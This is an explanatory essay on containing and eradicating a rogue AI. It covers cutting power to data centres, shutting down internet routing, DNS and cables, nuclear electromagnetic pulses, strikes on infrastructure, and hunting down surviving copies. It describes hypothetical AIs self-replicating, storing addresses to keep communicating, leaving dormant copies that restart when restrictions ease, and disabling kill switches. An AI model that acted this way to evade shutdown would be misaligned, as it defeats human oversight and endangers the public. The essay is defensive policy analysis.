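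The accidents in Virginia may make large sites easier to track. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for such sites by the end of 2026. Power Magazine reports that, under its draft rules, NERC would register sites with a connected load of at least 20 MW on a high-voltage line. NERC has also asked planners to collect the settings of the sites' backup systems. The aim is to keep the grid stable, but emergency planners could use the same information to predict what would happen if they disconnected a site.

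Officials would still know more about the buildings than about the computing inside them. Guidi needed two years to analyse 403 sites, and he says the industry is growing faster than anyone can track it. His team measured electricity and emissions, from which officials couldn't tell which model a server is running or who is using it. A 20 MW threshold would also miss a lot of computing. At 10 kilowatts per server, and ignoring the power needed for cooling, a site just below the threshold could run nearly 2,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run an AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

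The objection succeeds in case A. Axios is right that a powerful system has no single plug, because it runs on many servers, but its developer controls those servers and can stop the model on all of them. If the software fails to respond, staff can shut down the machines by hand. Cutting grid power matters only if the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its own site. Even then, somebody would probably have to go inside, because the generators could keep the machines running.

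The objection partly succeeds for stray copies (case B). The companies that own most of the accelerators suitable for a very large model can switch off a single server, once they know which one, without involving the grid or cutting off other customers. But a gaming computer running a small open-weight model uses no more electricity than a kettle, so a utility couldn't identify it from its electricity use. Without knowing where it was, the utility would have to black out the neighbourhood to cut it off.

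In case C, the large sites may be just as visible and the switches may work just as well, but customers depend on the AI. A more precise switch would spare unrelated users of the same building, but not people who rely on the AI itself, such as the patients of a hospital that needs it. Governments would therefore have to decide which of the AI's services to do without, and for how long.

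## Cutting off the internet

Responders can cut the power to a rogue AI only if they know which machines it is running on. Cutting the network might work without that knowledge. Copies on unlisted machines (case B) would keep running, but they could no longer send their weights elsewhere or break into distant computers. Vermeer considers three ways the United States might try to cut the network worldwide, and he has doubts about all of them.

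### How data finds its way

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks owned by telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and many others. Every connected device has a numerical address. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, using a shared set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and the neighbours pass this on to theirs. Nobody directs the process centrally. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet soon has no route to it, even though its cables and computers still work.

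The Domain Name System (DNS) is a directory that lets people use names instead of numbers. When someone types in a web address, a lookup server finds the matching number. If it has no recent answer stored, it first queries a root server, which directs it to the servers for the address's ending, such as .com or .de.

The data then travels over physical links. Some networks connect to each other privately, and many pass traffic to each other in shared buildings called exchange points. Submarine cables carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents.

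### Withdrawing the routes

A small group of backbone companies, called Tier 1 networks, can reach the whole internet by exchanging traffic with one another for free. Vermeer thinks nearly the entire internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their routes at once. That would require the US government to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, the withdrawals to take effect quickly, and the AI to be unable to set up fast routes of its own through smaller networks.

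There is no published list of Tier 1 companies, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Compelling the American ones to disconnect might isolate the United States while other countries kept exchanging traffic. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large disruption and might reverse it automatically. Another method would exploit a security extension to BGP that relies on certificates from a few central bodies. Whoever controlled those bodies could make other networks reject a backbone's routes, but few networks use the extension. In an informal 2022 survey of members of a routing-security scheme, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tried a test version.

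Two accidents give some idea of how routing failures spread. On 30 August 2020 a faulty filtering rule disrupted CenturyLink, one of the largest Tier 1 networks, for about five hours. Its routers kept advertising routes that no longer worked, so customers could not divert their traffic to other providers, but worldwide traffic fell by only about 3.5 per cent. On 4 October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected its own data centres during maintenance, and its directory servers then withdrew their routes automatically. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours, but other companies' sites stayed up. An owner can evidently take a network off the internet within minutes, so Vermeer's assumption about speed looks reasonable, but it would be hard to get all the other owners to do the same.

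Vermeer thinks the assumption about alternative routes may be the least realistic, because a capable AI might build new routes through systems it controlled. More generally, he suspects that an AI could communicate without the protocols designed to help people use the internet. His argument is stronger for the directory than for routing, because a router that has no route to an address discards the data, whoever sent it. To get around that, an AI would need an unbroken chain of routers or private links between its copies, which is much more than control of a few servers.

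### Taking down the directory

Vermeer considers DNS the easier target. There are 13 root servers, run by 12 operators. Nine of the operators are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would be dealing with American organizations and friendly governments. But each "server" is really a set of identical machines. There are nearly 2,000 machines across the 13 sets, and the operators would have to shut down or change every one.

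Little would change at first, because lookup servers keep recent answers and many network administrators keep their own copy of the root servers' file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day, but a fault in Germany's part of the directory suggests it could take longer. On 5 May 2026 the organisation that runs .de published broken security signatures, which made millions of names unreachable. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with a large public lookup service, reduced the effect by giving out stored answers that had expired. Lookup services could do the same in a deliberate shutdown, so a government might need their cooperation as well as the root operators'.

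The loss might barely affect an AI, which could store the addresses it needed in advance and use them directly. A list of a million names and addresses would be perhaps 50 MB, compared with about 27 GB for the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, one of the small models that copied itself in the replication experiment. The list would gradually go out of date, but copies would need only one another's addresses to stay in touch. Meanwhile, the people looking for them would lose most of their websites and e-mail. This is the easiest of the three methods for Washington to carry out, but probably the least useful against a capable AI.

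### Disconnecting exchanges and cables

Pulling out cables would work whatever protocol the AI used. But Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time, because there are more than 1,500 active internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Thousands of people would have to act at hundreds of sites, and nearly every country would have to agree.

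However, a few exchanges, in places such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn in Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20, along with key groups of submarine cables, would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. He gives no calculation, and one would be hard to make because so much traffic passes over private links. The share of traffic disrupted is also a poor measure of success, because most traffic is video and an AI could do a great deal with the small fraction that got through.

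Some countries are much easier to cut off than others. According to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a fault on one submarine cable in January 2026 reduced traffic in the Republic of Congo to 82 per cent below the expected level, and traffic took more than two days to recover. The United States and western Europe have far more cables, and their networks would reroute traffic if one failed.

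Vermeer also points out that large content companies have their own fibre and submarine cables, which bypass the public exchanges. Several of these companies are also among the biggest owners of accelerators, so a copy of a very large model would most likely be running on their machines. From there it might still reach other continents after the public exchanges were shut down. The companies could cut their private links, but someone would have to ask them to do it.

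### What happened when countries went offline

No one has tried to shut down the global internet, but several governments have shut down their own country's.

| Shutdown | Length | What kept working |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January–February 2011 | About five days | Landlines and, for the first few days, one internet provider |
| Afghanistan, September–October 2025 | About two days | Radio and some satellite links |
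| Iran, from 8 January 2026 | Near-total for at least ten days, then a partial return | Almost nothing at first, then approved domestic services |
| Iran, 28 February–26 May 2026 | 88 days | Domestic messaging and banking, and foreign access for approved users |

Egypt's providers withdrew their routes, which made the country unreachable. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) explains that Iran's authorities instead left most routes in place and filtered the traffic, so that they could give some people full access and the rest none. Less than 1 per cent of normal traffic got through. A government that controls its country's connections can therefore block almost all traffic for months.

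How much Iranians could still do online depended on the domestic network, a separate system of websites and services inside the country. Filterwatch's *Total Blackout* (2026) describes how the authorities cut that network too in January, along with landlines. They later reconnected banks and approved shopping, health and education platforms. In the second shutdown they kept the domestic network running from the start, and Ynet's *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* reports that people could use local messaging apps and banking services.

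Some traffic still got out. People shared approved connections, and the government cracked down on them for it. Others smuggled in terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, but these need power and a clear view of the sky. Analysts cited in The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026) said that even large numbers of terminals would not restore the country's connections. The authorities had also jammed Starlink in January. Philenews' *Ιράν* (2026) reports that users lost about 30 per cent of their data at first and up to 80 per cent in some areas. Vermeer expects satellites to be one of the paths that survive a shutdown, but Iran's experience suggests that a government could make them much less useful.

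The official exceptions may matter more than the leaks. In the first days of the January shutdown almost nothing got through, because no broad system of approved access existed yet. Madory's *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) shows that approved traffic grew steadily during the second shutdown, and that telephone companies began selling unfiltered connections to selected customers. Businesses could not wait indefinitely for access, and a shutdown meant to contain an AI would come under the same pressure. Each new exception would add another machine through which the AI might escape.

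Reconnection was slow as well. NetBlocks, a monitoring group, put connectivity at 86 per cent of normal within hours, but traffic at the end of May was about 60 per cent of its level before January, according to Filterwatch (2026). The two figures measure different things, since a network can be up while its users are still blocked or gone.

### What a shutdown costs

The OECD put the direct cost of Egypt's shutdown at about $90 million, or $18 million a day, mostly in lost telephone and internet revenue. In January an industry body put Iran's direct losses at more than $20 million a day (Şanlı, 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily*). By mid-April the communications minister put the cost at more than $35 million a day, or about $1.5 billion since the end of February (Iran International, 2026). At that rate, the full 88 days would have cost about $3.1 billion.

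Several other estimates are close to the minister's, but they support it less than they seem to. A fact-check by ASL19 (2026) traces the official figure to a ministry's initial estimate from January and says it is unclear how the ministry calculated it. A representative of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30–40 million a day. RFE/RL reports that he estimated indirect losses at a further $70–80 million, but the words ASL19 quotes suggest he meant $70–80 million as the total. He compared the damage to losing four bridges a day that had cost about $20 million each, which also comes to $80 million.

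Another widely quoted figure, about $37 million a day, comes from NetBlocks's calculator; Fox News reported its estimate of $37.4 million for the blackout in Iran that began in January 2026. The calculator bases its estimates on a model of the country's economy, not on observed losses. In 2019 it gave $61 million a day for Iran, according to Statista. Mitchell, in *Iran is Losing More than USD $1M GDP Daily from Blocking Internet*, reports only about $1.2 million a day from the Internet Society's calculator, which uses a different method, but that figure is for 600 days of partial blocking and mobile outages.

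The NetBlocks tool put the cost to the United States of a single day offline in 2019 at $7.3 billion, about an eighth of the country's daily output at the time. The kind of shutdown Vermeer has in mind would probably cost more. The tool estimates the loss from stopping the digital economy, but water systems, traffic control and much of industry now use the internet too, and no foreign supplier could step in during a global shutdown.

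Multiplying a daily figure by the number of days is also unreliable. In a short outage, some losses are only delays. Facebook was earning about $13 million an hour in 2021, so six hours offline cost it at most around $80 million, and less if advertisers spent the money later. In a long outage, firms run out of cash, and those that close may not reopen when the connection returns. Mint's *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran’s economy* (2026), published during the second shutdown, reported that many businesses had closed. All these figures are good enough to show that a wealthy country would lose billions of dollars a day, but not to compare a three-day shutdown with a three-week one.

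### Whether a partial disconnection would be enough

Vermeer asks whether the United States could disconnect the whole world by itself. A group of governments might achieve enough without a full disconnection. If each filtered the traffic at its own borders, none would have to seize control of foreign companies, and a rogue AI's copies would be separated by country. Filters like Iran's would have stopped the model that copied itself from country to country in the replication experiment, unless it found an approved connection. Vermeer leaves national measures out of his analysis, but he says in his conclusions that countries that had planned together could rely on them.

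Slower connections would hinder some activities much more than others. At 10 megabits per second, copying a trillion-parameter model would take nearly ten days, but Qwen3.6-27B could copy itself in six hours, too short a delay to contain it. The same link could carry more than a thousand short messages every second, enough for copies to coordinate. Bitcoin transactions, which are also tiny, offer a rough parallel. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that activity rose from about 20 per cent of its usual level to more than 75 per cent by the end of the second shutdown. The data can't show who sent the transactions or by what route, but limited connectivity was clearly enough to support most of the usual activity.

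So a partial disconnection could gain time against the largest models, which are also the most likely to be formidable opponents. It would help less against small ones. It would not remove copies of either kind that were already inside the border. Vermeer's three methods have the same limit, since they contain an AI without eradicating it.

Cutting off the internet is also harder to imagine in a country like the United States. Iran had spent years building a domestic network and bringing its foreign connections under state control, whereas American networks belong to many private companies that connect to one another as they please. Building the means to cut them off would also be dangerous, because a government could use it against its own people. Iran shut down its internet in January while its security forces were killing thousands of protesters.

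Deciding what to leave running would be the hardest part. If a government kept a domestic network for hospitals and payments, copies of the AI inside the country could use it too. If it cut everything, as Iran did at first, it would stop those services along with the AI. Iranians told Mint that they couldn't get their medical records after seeing a doctor, even with the domestic network on. Emergency calls are also at risk, because telephone companies now carry them over the same kinds of network as other data. The US telecoms regulator found that a 37-hour fault in CenturyLink's network in December 2018 kept at least 886 calls from reaching the emergency services.

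A more modest approach would be to disconnect only what the AI might attack. Madory found that one of Iran's state-owned oil and gas companies was already doing something like this. From 11 January it withdrew its routes at about five every evening and announced them again at eight the next morning. Water companies and power stations could do the same in an emergency if they had checked beforehand that they could run without a connection. This wouldn't stop an AI from spreading elsewhere, or help if it was already inside, but each operator could decide for itself and nobody would have to take a country offline.

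Responders depend on the network as much as anyone. During the 2021 outage, Facebook's engineers lost many of the internal tools they needed to fix it and had trouble getting into their own data centres. When the Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet, UN staff had to rely on radio and a few satellite links. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out who was behind the July break-in by comparing their records, which would have been much harder if they couldn't send them. Hugging Face analysed the attack with a model on its own machines, but a security team that uses a model in someone else's data centre would lose access to it as soon as the shutdown began.

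## Destroying the hardware, and when the damage is worth it

Shutting down the internet or the electricity supply leaves the computers intact, so an AI could start again once somebody restored service. Destroying the hardware would set it back for longer. Vermeer examines the most drastic way to do this, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. A government could use one to damage electronics across a region without knowing which machines the AI was running on.

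### How the pulse works

Vermeer takes most of his physics from Savage, Gilbert and Radasky's *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (2010), a report on the American power grid. A nuclear bomb that explodes more than about 30 km up sends out gamma rays, some of which travel down into denser air and knock electrons out of molecules there. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons in the same direction, so together they act like the current in a radio mast and send a very strong pulse to the ground. People below would feel no blast and receive no nuclear radiation. Only about a thousandth of the bomb's energy leaves it as gamma rays, and a bigger bomb does not reliably produce a stronger pulse.

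The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American electricity companies, describes the pulse's three parts in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*.

| Part | When it arrives | Strength | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Within billionths of a second | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Disrupts or damages electronics |
| E2 | From a millionth to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per metre | Resembles nearby lightning and should do little harm to the grid |
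| E3 | From one second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Resembles a severe solar storm and can cause blackouts |

Vermeer's plan relies on E1. Metal picks up this pulse as an aerial would, and longer pieces generally pick up more. At 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Equipment at the end of a long cable is in much more danger.

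Most places would receive far less than the maximum. In Savage and colleagues' example of a burst at 75 km, the average field over the exposed area was about a tenth of the peak. In one spot the pulse almost disappears, because the gamma rays heading there travel along the magnetic field, so the field cannot turn the electrons.

### Starfish Prime and the 2019 study

The only direct experience of E1 comes from a few American and Soviet tests in 1962. In the best known, Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a bomb 400 km above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific on the night of 8 July. About 30 strings of streetlights went out on Oahu, Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away.

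Some people have cited the streetlights as proof of what a pulse can do, while others have doubted that the pulse was responsible. Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, examined one of the failed strings and concluded that the pulse was responsible. The wires ran at an angle that let the voltage build up along them to about the level needed to break down a fuse-like safety device. The streetlights' own power supply then caused most of the melting. No bulbs failed, and the 30 strings held only about 1 per cent of the lights in the system.

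That effect was small, but Vittitoe estimated the peak field at Honolulu at only about 5,600 volts per metre, a ninth of the 50,000 that planners use as a benchmark. Hawaii in 1962 also relied on vacuum tubes and electromechanical relays, which Savage and colleagues consider hardier than modern electronics. The Soviet tests took place over land and damaged long power and telephone lines, radar systems and diesel generators, which data centres now use for backup power.

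Starfish Prime did more harm in space. The American Physical Society reports that the explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, because it left charged particles trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Responders who had already cut the internet's cables might be relying on satellites to communicate with one another.

EPRI published the main modern study in 2019, after three years of work with more than 60 American utilities. Its researchers exposed digital relays, which disconnect power lines when they detect a fault, to simulated pulses and modelled the pulses that relays would receive in a real attack. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, a moderately strong E1 pulse could disrupt or damage about 5 per cent of the relays at the ends of transmission lines in one of the country's large linked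 grids, and a more severe one about 15 per cent. E3 could black out several states. The researchers found no support for the belief that a pulse would leave the whole country without power for years, though E1 damage could greatly slow recovery from a blackout.

The study covered only the transmission system, not power stations, local distribution or customers' own equipment, so it gives no failure rate for data centres. Its critics think it is too reassuring even about the grid. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that policymakers who relied on the study's methods and conclusions would fail to put effective protection in place. The utilities behind the study would have to pay for much of that protection, which is a reason to check its assumptions but doesn't show that they are wrong.

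If the critics are right, a government that used a pulse against an AI would do more damage to the AI's electricity supply, but also to everyone else's.

### What a building does to the pulse

An AI running in a data centre would have several layers of incidental protection. Vermeer gives the example of a windowless building with metal siding, which reduces the field inside by 20 decibels, or a factor of ten. A field of 50,000 volts per metre outside would be 5,000 inside, and a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry give less protection, though still a significant amount. Many devices also have components that guard against static electricity, but how much these would help varies widely and is hard to predict.

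EPRI's tests show where this protection might fail. In *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, Horton (2019) reports that relays withstood direct exposure better than expected and that a control building with metal on all six sides protected them adequately. But long cables picked up larger surges than expected, and relays failed at lower voltages than expected when surges were fed straight into them. Data centres send most of their data over optical fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity, but their power arrives through metal cables.

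Surge protectors can block some of the pulse that comes in along the cables. Many existing ones were installed for lightning, which builds up far more slowly than E1. Llanes, Halligan and colleagues tested this type in *Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Effects on Transient Voltage Surge Suppressors* (2020) because nobody knew how it would respond to HEMP. But by November 2020 CenterPoint Energy, a Houston utility, was using a shielded control system that had withstood the full 50,000 volts per metre in EPRI's tests. A cloud company, or a rogue AI with money and time to prepare, could buy similar equipment.

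### How many bombs it would take

Popular accounts often say a single bomb could disable the whole United States, while Vermeer estimates it would take 50 to 100. The difference comes mainly from different assumptions about how strong a field is needed. A burst 200 km up, the height in EPRI's study, reaches about 7.8 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the contiguous United States. But the study's central estimate of the peak field was 25,000 volts per metre, and most places would get much less.

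Vermeer sets the threshold at 75 per cent of the peak field, or 37,500 volts per metre if the peak is 50,000. The bomb generally has to explode below 100 km to produce a peak that strong. The pulse then still reaches more than a million square kilometres, but meets the threshold over only about 100,000. He read these areas off a diagram by Savage and colleagues, so they are rough. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so covering it would take about 80 bursts, which is in the middle of his range.

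For the world, Vermeer supposes that a government needs to hit only a tenth of the land. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so hitting a tenth of it would take 150 bursts covering 100,000 square kilometres each. Hitting all of it would take 1,500. These totals assume that the strong areas fit together without overlap, which real ones would not.

A government that knew where the data centres were could use far fewer bursts, but each would still cover about 100,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 178 km. A burst over the data centres of northern Virginia would also cover Washington, Baltimore and Richmond.

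### What would have to be true

Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold for HEMP to be a viable option. One is that the pulse would do enough damage to the AI's equipment, which he doubts anyone could establish without setting one off. He adds that large computing sites may be especially well shielded. The pulse might still cut their power by bringing down the grid, but they have generators. Most homes, shops and small clinics don't, so the blackout would affect people before it affected the AI.

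Another is that the government has enough suitable weapons and can get them to the right places. The US government reported a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, so 150 is possible, but the warheads also need appropriate designs and missiles that can carry them to the right height. Each burst disturbs the upper atmosphere, which would have to settle before the next one, and nobody knows how long that would take. The gaps would give the AI and other governments a chance to react.

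The last assumption Vermeer lists concerns those governments. It is that nuclear-armed adversaries would not retaliate on a massive scale. Without prior agreement and a credible way to signal what it was doing, the United States would appear to be launching a first strike. Its missiles would be heading for other countries, and a government tracking them could not tell whether the warheads would explode in space or over its cities. Even if that government believed the explanation, it would be about to lose much of its electricity and communications because of a decision made in Washington. Vermeer thinks partner nations might also retaliate.

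A direct line between capitals would help a little. In 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither government has said it would accept nuclear explosions over its territory as a response to one. A government could avoid much of the danger by using the weapons only over its own land, but this would leave copies of the AI in other countries untouched.

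The remaining assumption is that the pulse would hinder the AI in achieving its aims more than it hindered people in trying to survive. Every broad countermeasure, nuclear or not, relies on the same assumption.

### Strikes on data centres and power plants

Conventional missiles and bombs could destroy computers without the dangers of nuclear weapons. Vermeer left out conventional strikes on power and computing infrastructure, along with high-powered microwave weapons, which disable electronics with a beam. After what he calls an initial, cursory examination, he concluded that giving either global reach would be difficult. He lists both as subjects for future work.

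Destroying the hardware is difficult because there are so many targets. The United States alone has hundreds of large data centres, and some smaller ones could also run an AI. Many more are in other countries, where a strike without the government's consent would be an attack on the country. The planners also need to know which building to hit, and if they know that, it is usually better to have the owner switch off the machines. A strike makes most sense when the owner refuses, or when people can no longer get into the building safely.

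Recent wars show how cloud services cope with losing a building. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Russia had aimed missiles at a Ukrainian government data centre early in its invasion. Ukraine had changed its law shortly before to let government data move to cloud companies, and its services kept running from data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon said that in March 2026 drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon designs its services to survive the loss of one site, but losing two in the same region disrupted them, and it advised customers to move their work to other regions.

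A few well-placed hits can therefore overwhelm the spare capacity in one region. But customers who already had copies elsewhere could carry on, and so could a rogue AI with copies on several continents. The hits would hurt a very large model more than a small one, because the larger model would have to compete with displaced paying customers for servers able to run it.

Power plants are worse targets for stopping an AI. Backup generators would keep its data centres running for a time, while hospitals competed with them for diesel and everyone else went without power. Replacing large transformers or turbines can take years, so the damage might last long after the AI was gone.

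### Whether an action is worth its cost

In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer remarks that people propose "wild options" without considering whether they would create as many problems as they solve. A countermeasure is worth using only if the expected harm it averts is greater than the harm it does. Let *H* be the harm from the catastrophe, *C* the harm the countermeasure does, *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe without the countermeasure and *p*₁ the chance with it. The countermeasure is worthwhile when (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*H* > *C*.

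Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage and has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and two possible actions would each do 20 units of damage. These numbers are invented.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm from it | Cost of acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Weak action | 40% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Strong action | 10% | 10 | 20 | 30 |

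The weak action saves 10 but does 20 in damage, so it fails the test. The strong one saves 40 and does the same damage, so it passes. An action that does this much damage has to bring the chance below 30 per cent to be worth using.

P5 therefore supports the pessimist's argument less than it seems to. Broad tools would hurt the people who used them, and with HEMP the harm would be enormous, but that doesn't rule out using a tool that works. P5 becomes a strong objection when P4 is also true, because people would then suffer all of that harm for a small reduction in risk.

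Uncertainty about whether a tool works can have the same effect. If the strong action has only an even chance of working, and otherwise leaves the danger at 50 per cent, the expected chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent and the action only breaks even. A side effect can also cancel the benefit. If the strong action has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, also counted as a loss of 100, the total expected loss rises from 30 to 50, the same as for doing nothing.

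Less damaging alternatives matter as well. Suppose that cutting the power to a group of data centres does 2 units of damage and lowers the chance to 20 per cent. The total expected damage is then 22, which is less than with the strong action. Using the strong action afterwards, to go from 20 per cent to 10, would do 20 units of damage to prevent an expected 10. But if the power cut fails and the chance is still 50 per cent, the strong action is worth the damage again. So it can be reasonable to reject a terrible option as a first step but keep it as a last resort.

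An internet shutdown looks better than HEMP by this standard. At the 2019 estimate of $7.3 billion a day, three days offline would cost the United States about $22 billion. To justify that cost, the shutdown would have to lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by only 0.22 percentage points, or by 2.2 points if the true cost were ten times as high. But the reduction might be smaller than that if the AI could keep operating without the network, and the estimate leaves out other countries' losses.

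### Weakening the AI more than people

Few actions would end the emergency at once. If some of the AI survived, people would have to keep fighting it with whatever the action had left them. So the action must also weaken the AI more than it weakens people's ability to keep resisting, a condition Vermeer sets for HEMP.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 servers and its opponents have 10,000. A pulse destroys half of the AI's servers and 80 per cent of its opponents', leaving 500 against 2,000. The AI has suffered a serious loss, but its opponents' advantage has fallen from 10:1 to 4:1. Counting servers is a crude measure, though. If the AI needed 600 servers to keep running, it could no longer run, and the lost advantage wouldn't matter.

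How quickly each side recovers may matter more than how much it loses at first. Vermeer worries about an AI that could restore itself from backups or use robots with enough shielding to survive the pulse. People would need computers, telephones and electricity to find and fight what was left of it, and would also need to keep water and food moving. But people can live without electronics, however badly, and an AI cannot run without them, so total destruction would favour people in that respect, though a terrible number of them would die. After partial destruction, the side that can repair things faster would have the advantage.

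This condition is a check on *p*₁. An action could raise the chance of catastrophe if it cripples the AI's opponents more than it cripples the AI, and the cost test would then reject it regardless of how much damage it does. The condition is still worth checking separately, because a planner who looks only at the size of the threat may approve an action that makes human defeat more likely.

### Why the verdict depends on the case

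Suppose that a HEMP attack does 60 units of harm and the catastrophe still does 100. When copies are running on unlisted machines (case B) but have not gained control of anything essential, the chance of catastrophe might be 30 per cent. Even a pulse that removed the danger entirely would then prevent only 30 units of expected harm, less than the 60 it would cause.

A pulse would probably fail the relative test too, because it can't pick out the AI's machines and would destroy a similar share of everyone's. People would lose machines they need every day, while a few surviving copies could be enough for the AI to start spreading again. If 1,000 copies each had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, about 100 would survive. Conventional strikes do better only against a very large model running at a few known sites, and the owners of those sites could usually stop the model themselves.

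With an AI built into essential systems (case C), people may have run out of gentler options, and the chance of catastrophe without action might be 90 per cent. If the same attack cuts that to 20 per cent, it is worth the damage, because the reduction of 70 points exceeds the 60 assigned to the attack's own harm. But 60 is probably too low for this case, since the attack would destroy the hospitals' and power companies' systems along with the AI. If the AI still needs human crews, the pulse may stop it by stopping the society that maintains it, which is much of the harm people were trying to avoid.

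Desperate measures are easiest to justify against an AI that can manage without people, but that AI is also the most likely to survive them, because it could repair itself while people struggled to restore the water supply. An electromagnetic pulse would be more likely to work earlier, before the AI could repair itself, but a government would then have weaker evidence that the danger justified using one.

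## Removing every copy

An AI can survive a shutdown, so *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts a separate stage between containing an AI and returning to normal, in which people find and remove whatever is left of it. Gruetzemacher argues that if they lift the restrictions first, they return to the situation they were in before containment. They would know more about the AI than before, but they would already have gone through one shutdown and might soon need another.

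An AI that expected a shutdown might also leave dormant copies behind. Gruetzemacher imagines a copy that is stored in pieces on household devices and restarts when news reports suggest that people are relaxing the restrictions. He accepts that it might run very slowly. But if such copies are possible, a quiet network is weak evidence that the AI is gone, and after a few quiet weeks people would badly want to reconnect. He offers only two sure remedies, which are to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace all the network and computing equipment. He doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage already came close to threatening human survival.

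### How thorough a search has to be

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and searchers have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find every copy is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the chance of finding each copy is 99 per cent, the chance of finding them all falls to about one in 23,000.

| Chance of finding each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
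|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The number of copies matters as much as the quality of the search. A search that is almost certain to miss at least one of 1,000 copies would have a 90% chance of finding every copy if there were only ten. Early containment that limits the number of copies therefore makes eradication far more likely to succeed, which is a reason to assess the tools together.

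However, the chances of finding each copy are unlikely to be independent. If all 1,000 hide in the same way, a method that finds one may find them all. In the extreme case, a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy is also a 99 per cent chance of finding them all, and the calculation above greatly underestimates the chance of success. But the 99 per cent could also be an average across 990 copies that searchers are certain to find and ten on machines they can't reach, in which case the search would fail. The calculation also leaves out any copies the AI makes during the search, and the chance that the remaining copies change their behaviour when others disappear.

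Searching twice helps if the second search has different weaknesses. Two independent searches that each find 99 per cent of copies would together find 99.99 per cent, which raises the chance of clearing all 1,000 from almost nothing to 90 per cent. Comparing the two lists also helps investigators estimate how many copies both searches missed. If each search finds 900 copies and 810 are on both lists, there are probably about 1,000 in all, about ten of which both searches missed. If the second search misses the same copies as the first, it finds nothing new and the estimate is too low.

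Nobody knows the real chance of finding a copy. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) considers the related problem of detecting the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which kept moving their control of the operation between short-lived computing environments. It concludes that researchers have not established which detection methods would catch most of such a swarm, or how many false alarms those methods would raise. False alarms would be a serious burden in a worldwide search. If searchers checked four million accelerators and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have to deal with about 4,000 machines with no copy on them, as well as the real copies.

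### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

People could not inspect that many machines by hand, so Vermeer considers sending software to do it. He proposes two kinds of program that would spread from computer to computer, as the rogue AI had.

He calls the first kind digital vermin, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto the machines where the AI was running and use up the computing power with pointless calculations, much as an invasive pest eats another species' food. They might starve the AI of computing power or help people locate it, but they would not remove it. They would need to be good at breaking into computers and staying there, and able to modify themselves to suit new environments and survive the AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so people could remove them afterwards, though Vermeer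 treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

The second kind, hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI and delete it. It would need the same skill at breaking in, enough ability to defeat an opponent that adapts, and some guarantee that it would stay under human control or share human aims. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that has to wait for permission may lose to an AI that doesn't, but giving it the same freedom could turn it into a second rogue AI. A separate AI could supervise it, but this might slow it down too much. Vermeer introduces both proposals as narrow tools with little or no agency, which is hard to reconcile with a program that rewrites itself or fights an adaptable enemy.

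The defenders' main advantage would be hardware. A rogue AI on stolen machines would have to use whatever computing power it could find, whereas a government could give a hunter AI whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided more computing power makes an AI more capable.

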